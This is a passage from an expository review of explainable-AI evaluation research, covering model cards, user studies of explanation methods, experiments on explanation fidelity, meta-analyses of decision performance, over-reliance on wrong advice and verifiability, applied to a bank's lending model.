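Writing a good card does not take long. In the study by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in an average of 40 minutes each. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, used a language model to generate cards for 48 models from files such as research papers and configuration data. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The research papers were the most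 important input, but most models in the 2026 audit do not link to one. A generated card also can't show how well an explanation method performed if nobody recorded a test.

There seems to be no comparable count of Explainability Fact Sheets or XAI Toolsheets, and the model-card audits did not look for them. Sokol and Flach's own sheet for LIME does not show that other developers use the format. A bank that wants such a sheet should therefore require it in the contract and specify which test results it must contain.

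## Do explanations that meet the requirements help people?

Researchers who invent explanation methods seldom test them with people. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced such methods at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples in which the explanation looked reasonable. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%. Only 23% of the papers with user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all 312 papers. Quantitative tests became slightly more common over the years, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

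Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found in Scopus, a database of research literature, only 128 (0.7%) had tested an explanation method with people.

The two studies counted different things. Nauta and colleagues read papers that proposed a new method, whereas the Scopus search covered any paper with a term such as "explainable AI" in its title or abstract, which can include papers that only apply an existing tool. Suh and colleagues looked for tests only in the 253 papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They must have missed many tests, because their search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for them. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable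 AI Systems*, a review with a different search, included 229 reports of experiments with people. The 0.7% figure is therefore a lower bound. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%.

Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many tested little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad explanation.

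### Three levels of evaluation

Nauta and colleagues use a scheme by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, which divides evaluations into three levels:

- *Application-grounded*: experts do their real task, as when loan officers decide on applications with the bank's own system.
- *Human-grounded*: lay people do a simplified task, as when volunteers predict what the loan model will decide.
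- *Functionally grounded*: a computer calculates a substitute, such as infidelity, without any participants.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think automated scores work best as a substitute for studies with people once such studies have confirmed that a type of model is interpretable. Defenders of automated scores answer that a computer can compare thousands of variants of an explanation, far more than any study with people could.

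A common human-grounded task is *forward simulation*, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The earlier requirement that 80 of 100 applicants predict the lender's decision is a test of this kind. Common sense can distort the result, because most people would guess that a lender refuses someone with an unstable income and high debt even if they had not understood the explanation.

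### Does a more correct explanation bring more understanding?

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a forward simulation task in which common sense does not help. Participants saw a curve of 200 points, made of random ups and downs plus one added peak or valley 30 points wide. A simulated AI labelled the curve "Class A" if the added feature was a peak and "Class B" if it was a valley. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot by eye. A heatmap, drawn to look like a feature attribution, highlighted the added feature. Participants still had to work out that the shape under the highlight decided the class.

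The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of training a model, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it worse by exact amounts. They shifted the highlight sideways so that it overlapped with the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and randomly assigned each participant to one of these levels. The 200 participants, recruited online, lived in the UK or the US and had at least a bachelor's degree. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted the answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

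| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons. They treated a loss of ten percentage points, or two more errors in 20 curves, as the smallest loss that matters. The effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

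| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | Effect size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | −0.31 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | −0.76 | Meaningful loss |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | −0.87 | Meaningful loss |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | −0.51 | Meaningful loss |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | −0.15 | No meaningful loss |

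Better fidelity therefore improved understanding between 70% and 85% overlap, made no meaningful difference between 55% and 70%, and may or may not have helped above 85%. Baer and colleagues see a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. However, accuracy at 70% overlap was already so close to guessing that it could hardly fall further. The lack of change between 55% and 70% therefore probably shows that the explanation had stopped being useful, not that people tolerate errors well.

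Even with perfect explanations (full overlap), only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, and many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, 12 could describe the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern, so people can learn to predict a model without being able to say how it works. In all four groups, some participants wrote only about the coloured areas, not the curve beneath them.

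People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works, although the group as a whole did barely better than guessing. With full overlap, 59% agreed. If a bank asks applicants whether they understood their letter, many could therefore say yes even though they learned almost nothing from it.

Baer and colleagues tested one kind of error, in one kind of explanation, on artificial data. Real attribution methods make other errors, such as scattering importance over many features. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a bad one is worse than none. The 85% measures the overlap between two regions, so it can't be used to judge, for example, a surrogate that agrees with a lending model on 85% of applications.

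According to Baer and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. But studies that compared real explanation methods on images found no clear link between fidelity scores and people's performance, perhaps because participants could recognise the pictures without help.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

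Someone who can predict a model's output may still make poor decisions when using the model. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between options, such as whether a review was genuine or fake. People who saw an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people without any support by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of this benefit came from the prediction. They did better than people who saw only the prediction by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw explanations would beat a random person who saw only the prediction about 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations had no effect.

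The small remainder shrinks further in the better studies. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting:

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05, not significant |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect is 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. The effects of feature attributions (0.11), examples (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) do not differ reliably from one another.

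Explanations can help in some settings even if their average effect is near zero, and experts might use them better than the lay people in many experiments. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. Later they saw the same images with the diagnosis, the visual characteristics behind it and the areas where the AI had found them. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which was statistically significant. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

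The gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per doctor, and it may not have come from the explanations. All the doctors saw the images without explanations first, so seeing them a second time may have helped. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, citing research in which doctors rarely recognised medical images they had seen before. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked with and without explanations, because learning can distort the comparison.

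The dermatologists may also have trusted the AI more when it gave explanations. In the 753 cases analysed for eye movements, they disagreed with it 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The AI's accuracy on its test images, measured the same way as the doctors', was 86.5%, so doctors who followed it more often would tend to score higher even if they learned nothing from the explanations.

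Reviews of medical studies seem to disagree about whether explanations help. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, diagnoses improved in 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, did not change it in six and worsened it in two. Much of the gap is probably due to what the studies compared. Those in the first review mostly compared doctors before and after they received help, which could include the AI's prediction as well as the explanation. Haag's two averages differ for the same reason.

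A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers needs a comparison group that sees only the model's predictions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, it would have to test about 1,900 people in each group. Few banks could do this, but a smaller study could still reveal whether explanations cause serious harm.

### Reliance on wrong advice

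Explanations are most likely to do harm when they make a model's wrong answer more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of an AI's predictions. People followed the predictions more often when given explanations, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy did not change.

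Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, they answered 48.8% correctly, while their confidence increased over the experiment. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so most would probably have done better by accepting every answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the more convincing a language model's explanations of its own answers were, the worse people were at spotting wrong answers.

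If explanations make people agree with a model more often, the average decision can improve even if nobody gets better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a lending model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and explanations make loan officers five percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. The officers then accept four more correct predictions and one more wrong one, a net gain of three good decisions. If the model were right only half the time, the net gain would be zero.

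This may be what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which measured *appropriate reliance*, meaning following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. People who saw explanations did not overrule wrong advice measurably less often. But the effect of explanations on agreement was no different for right and wrong advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

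Some results are more encouraging. Two studies of clinicians in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations of incorrect advice lowered trust in the AI, as a hospital would want. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people interpreting radiology reports sometimes moved to the right answer after reading the explanation, even when both they and the AI had been wrong. In those cases, the explanation did more than persuade them to agree with the AI.

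To guard against explanations that make loan officers trust wrong predictions, a contract can include this requirement: *on applications where the model is wrong, loan officers who see explanations shall overrule it at least as often as officers who see only the prediction.* The test needs past loans with known outcomes and a margin for chance differences. It can't cover applicants the bank wrongly refused, because the bank knows only whether the applicants it approved repaid. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people who oversee the model should be aware of automation bias, and the test would also give the bank evidence about that.

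### Can the person verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and offers this as the reason explanations rarely improve decisions.

In their main example, an AI predicts that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit and highlights the path as its explanation. A person can follow the highlighted path in a few seconds and reject it if it runs through a wall. Without the highlight, they would have to solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. The explanation therefore lets people catch the AI's mistakes and work only on those mazes. The check can confirm that a maze has a solution, but a faulty path does not prove that no other path exists.

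A feature attribution usually doesn't help people check whether a prediction is correct. If high debt has the largest SHAP value in a predicted default, the loan officer learns something about the model but still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. Officers who already distrust people with high debt may take the explanation as confirmation, and those who don't may find reasons to dismiss the score. Officers also can't safely judge the prediction by whether the explanation fits their own knowledge, because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a good model can use suppressor variables that an expert would consider irrelevant.

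Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They look for *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

| Could people verify the answer? | Results | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | All 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, but the AI's prediction and confidence achieved it without explanations too |

This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the outcomes had been published. The tasks also differed in other ways. Four of the five successes involved answering questions, where a passage from a reliable source can show whether an answer is right, and the fifth was the maze. The failures included predicting loan repayment, income and reoffending. There may be no explanation that would help with lending decisions, or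 nobody may have found the right one yet. An experiment would have to vary verifiability within a single task to distinguish between these possibilities.

The dermatologists' results only partly fit the theory. The dermatologists could check whether the characteristic was present in the marked area, which helps somewhat in verifying a diagnosis, and their accuracy rose slightly. But their average accuracy with explanations was still below the AI's accuracy on its test images, so the study does not demonstrate complementary performance.

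Explanations might instead help people use information they already have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on average, whether or not it confirms any single answer. They prove that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because a program calculates it from the case and the prediction, so it can't add information about the outcome. But a real loan officer might give too much weight to short credit histories, and could learn from explanations of many cases to give them less, even though no single explanation would prove that an applicant will repay.

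The proof lets a bank estimate the possible benefit of explanations before it recruits anyone. Suppose 70% of applicants repay, so approving everyone is right 70% of the time, and the best possible use of the application files is right 72% of the time. No explanation drawn from those files could then raise officers' accuracy above 72%. Guo and colleagues applied this idea to a medical decision based on patient data and chest X-rays, and found that perfect use of the data would improve the result by about 25% over ignoring it. Similar past cases carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP scores did, but far less than the full data.

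It is uncertain how often people learn from explanations in this way. Haag's small average effect for feature attributions is consistent with some learning, but it could also arise because people agree more often with an AI that is mostly correct. A bank should therefore not expect attributions to improve its approval decisions much. Fok and Weld's advice to look for explanations that people can verify is a better starting point, even if their theory is too strict.

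Fok and Weld also say that fidelity is largely irrelevant when people receive advice from an AI and make the decision themselves. They accept that faithful explanations may be useful for finding faults in a model. An applicant who has been refused a loan is in a different position from a loan officer, because the applicant wants to know what the model did and what would change its decision. The applicant can check some of this. If the refusal letter says that the model used an income of £30,000, a payslip may show that the figure is wrong.

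### Catalogue items tested with people

Researchers have tested some items from the catalogues with people far more than others.

| Item | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Soundness | Baer and colleagues tested four levels; older experiments compared right and wrong explanations |
| Explanation family | Haag found no reliable difference between attributions, examples and counterfactuals |
| Interactiveness | Two of the successes in Fok and Weld's table, both in answering questions |
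| Confidence | An experiment on fact-checking |
| Actionability | A comparison by clinicians |
| Personalisation, novelty, chronology | Neither Haag nor Fok and Weld single out any test |

The fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict, and let people choose between using the verdict and doing more research. This is a sensible way to test statements of confidence, because they are meant to show people when to look further.

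These collections contain little evidence that personalisation helps. Nauta and colleagues found only four papers with an automated test of context, the property closest to personalisation among their twelve, and two of those calculated how hard it would be to act on a counterfactual. Haag wanted to examine whether the effect of explanations depends on people's knowledge of AI, but too few experiments had reported suitable data. Individual experiments on personalisation, novelty or chronology may exist, but a supplier that promises personalised explanations should have to produce its own evidence that they help.

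Studies of AI in medicine often don't even test whether users understand the explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans done at the patient's side. Two showed explanations to the staff, and none checked whether the staff understood them.

On actionability, clinicians in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared explanations of a model that predicts whether a patient needs to be admitted to hospital. Their opinions can help a hospital choose a format, but they do not show that anyone acted on an explanation successfully. Haag's result for counterfactuals does not show this either, because the experiments measured how well people classified cases, which is not the task refused applicants face. To find out whether its letters are actionable, the bank would have to follow applicants until they apply again and compare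 approval rates between those who received counterfactuals and those who received only a list of reasons.
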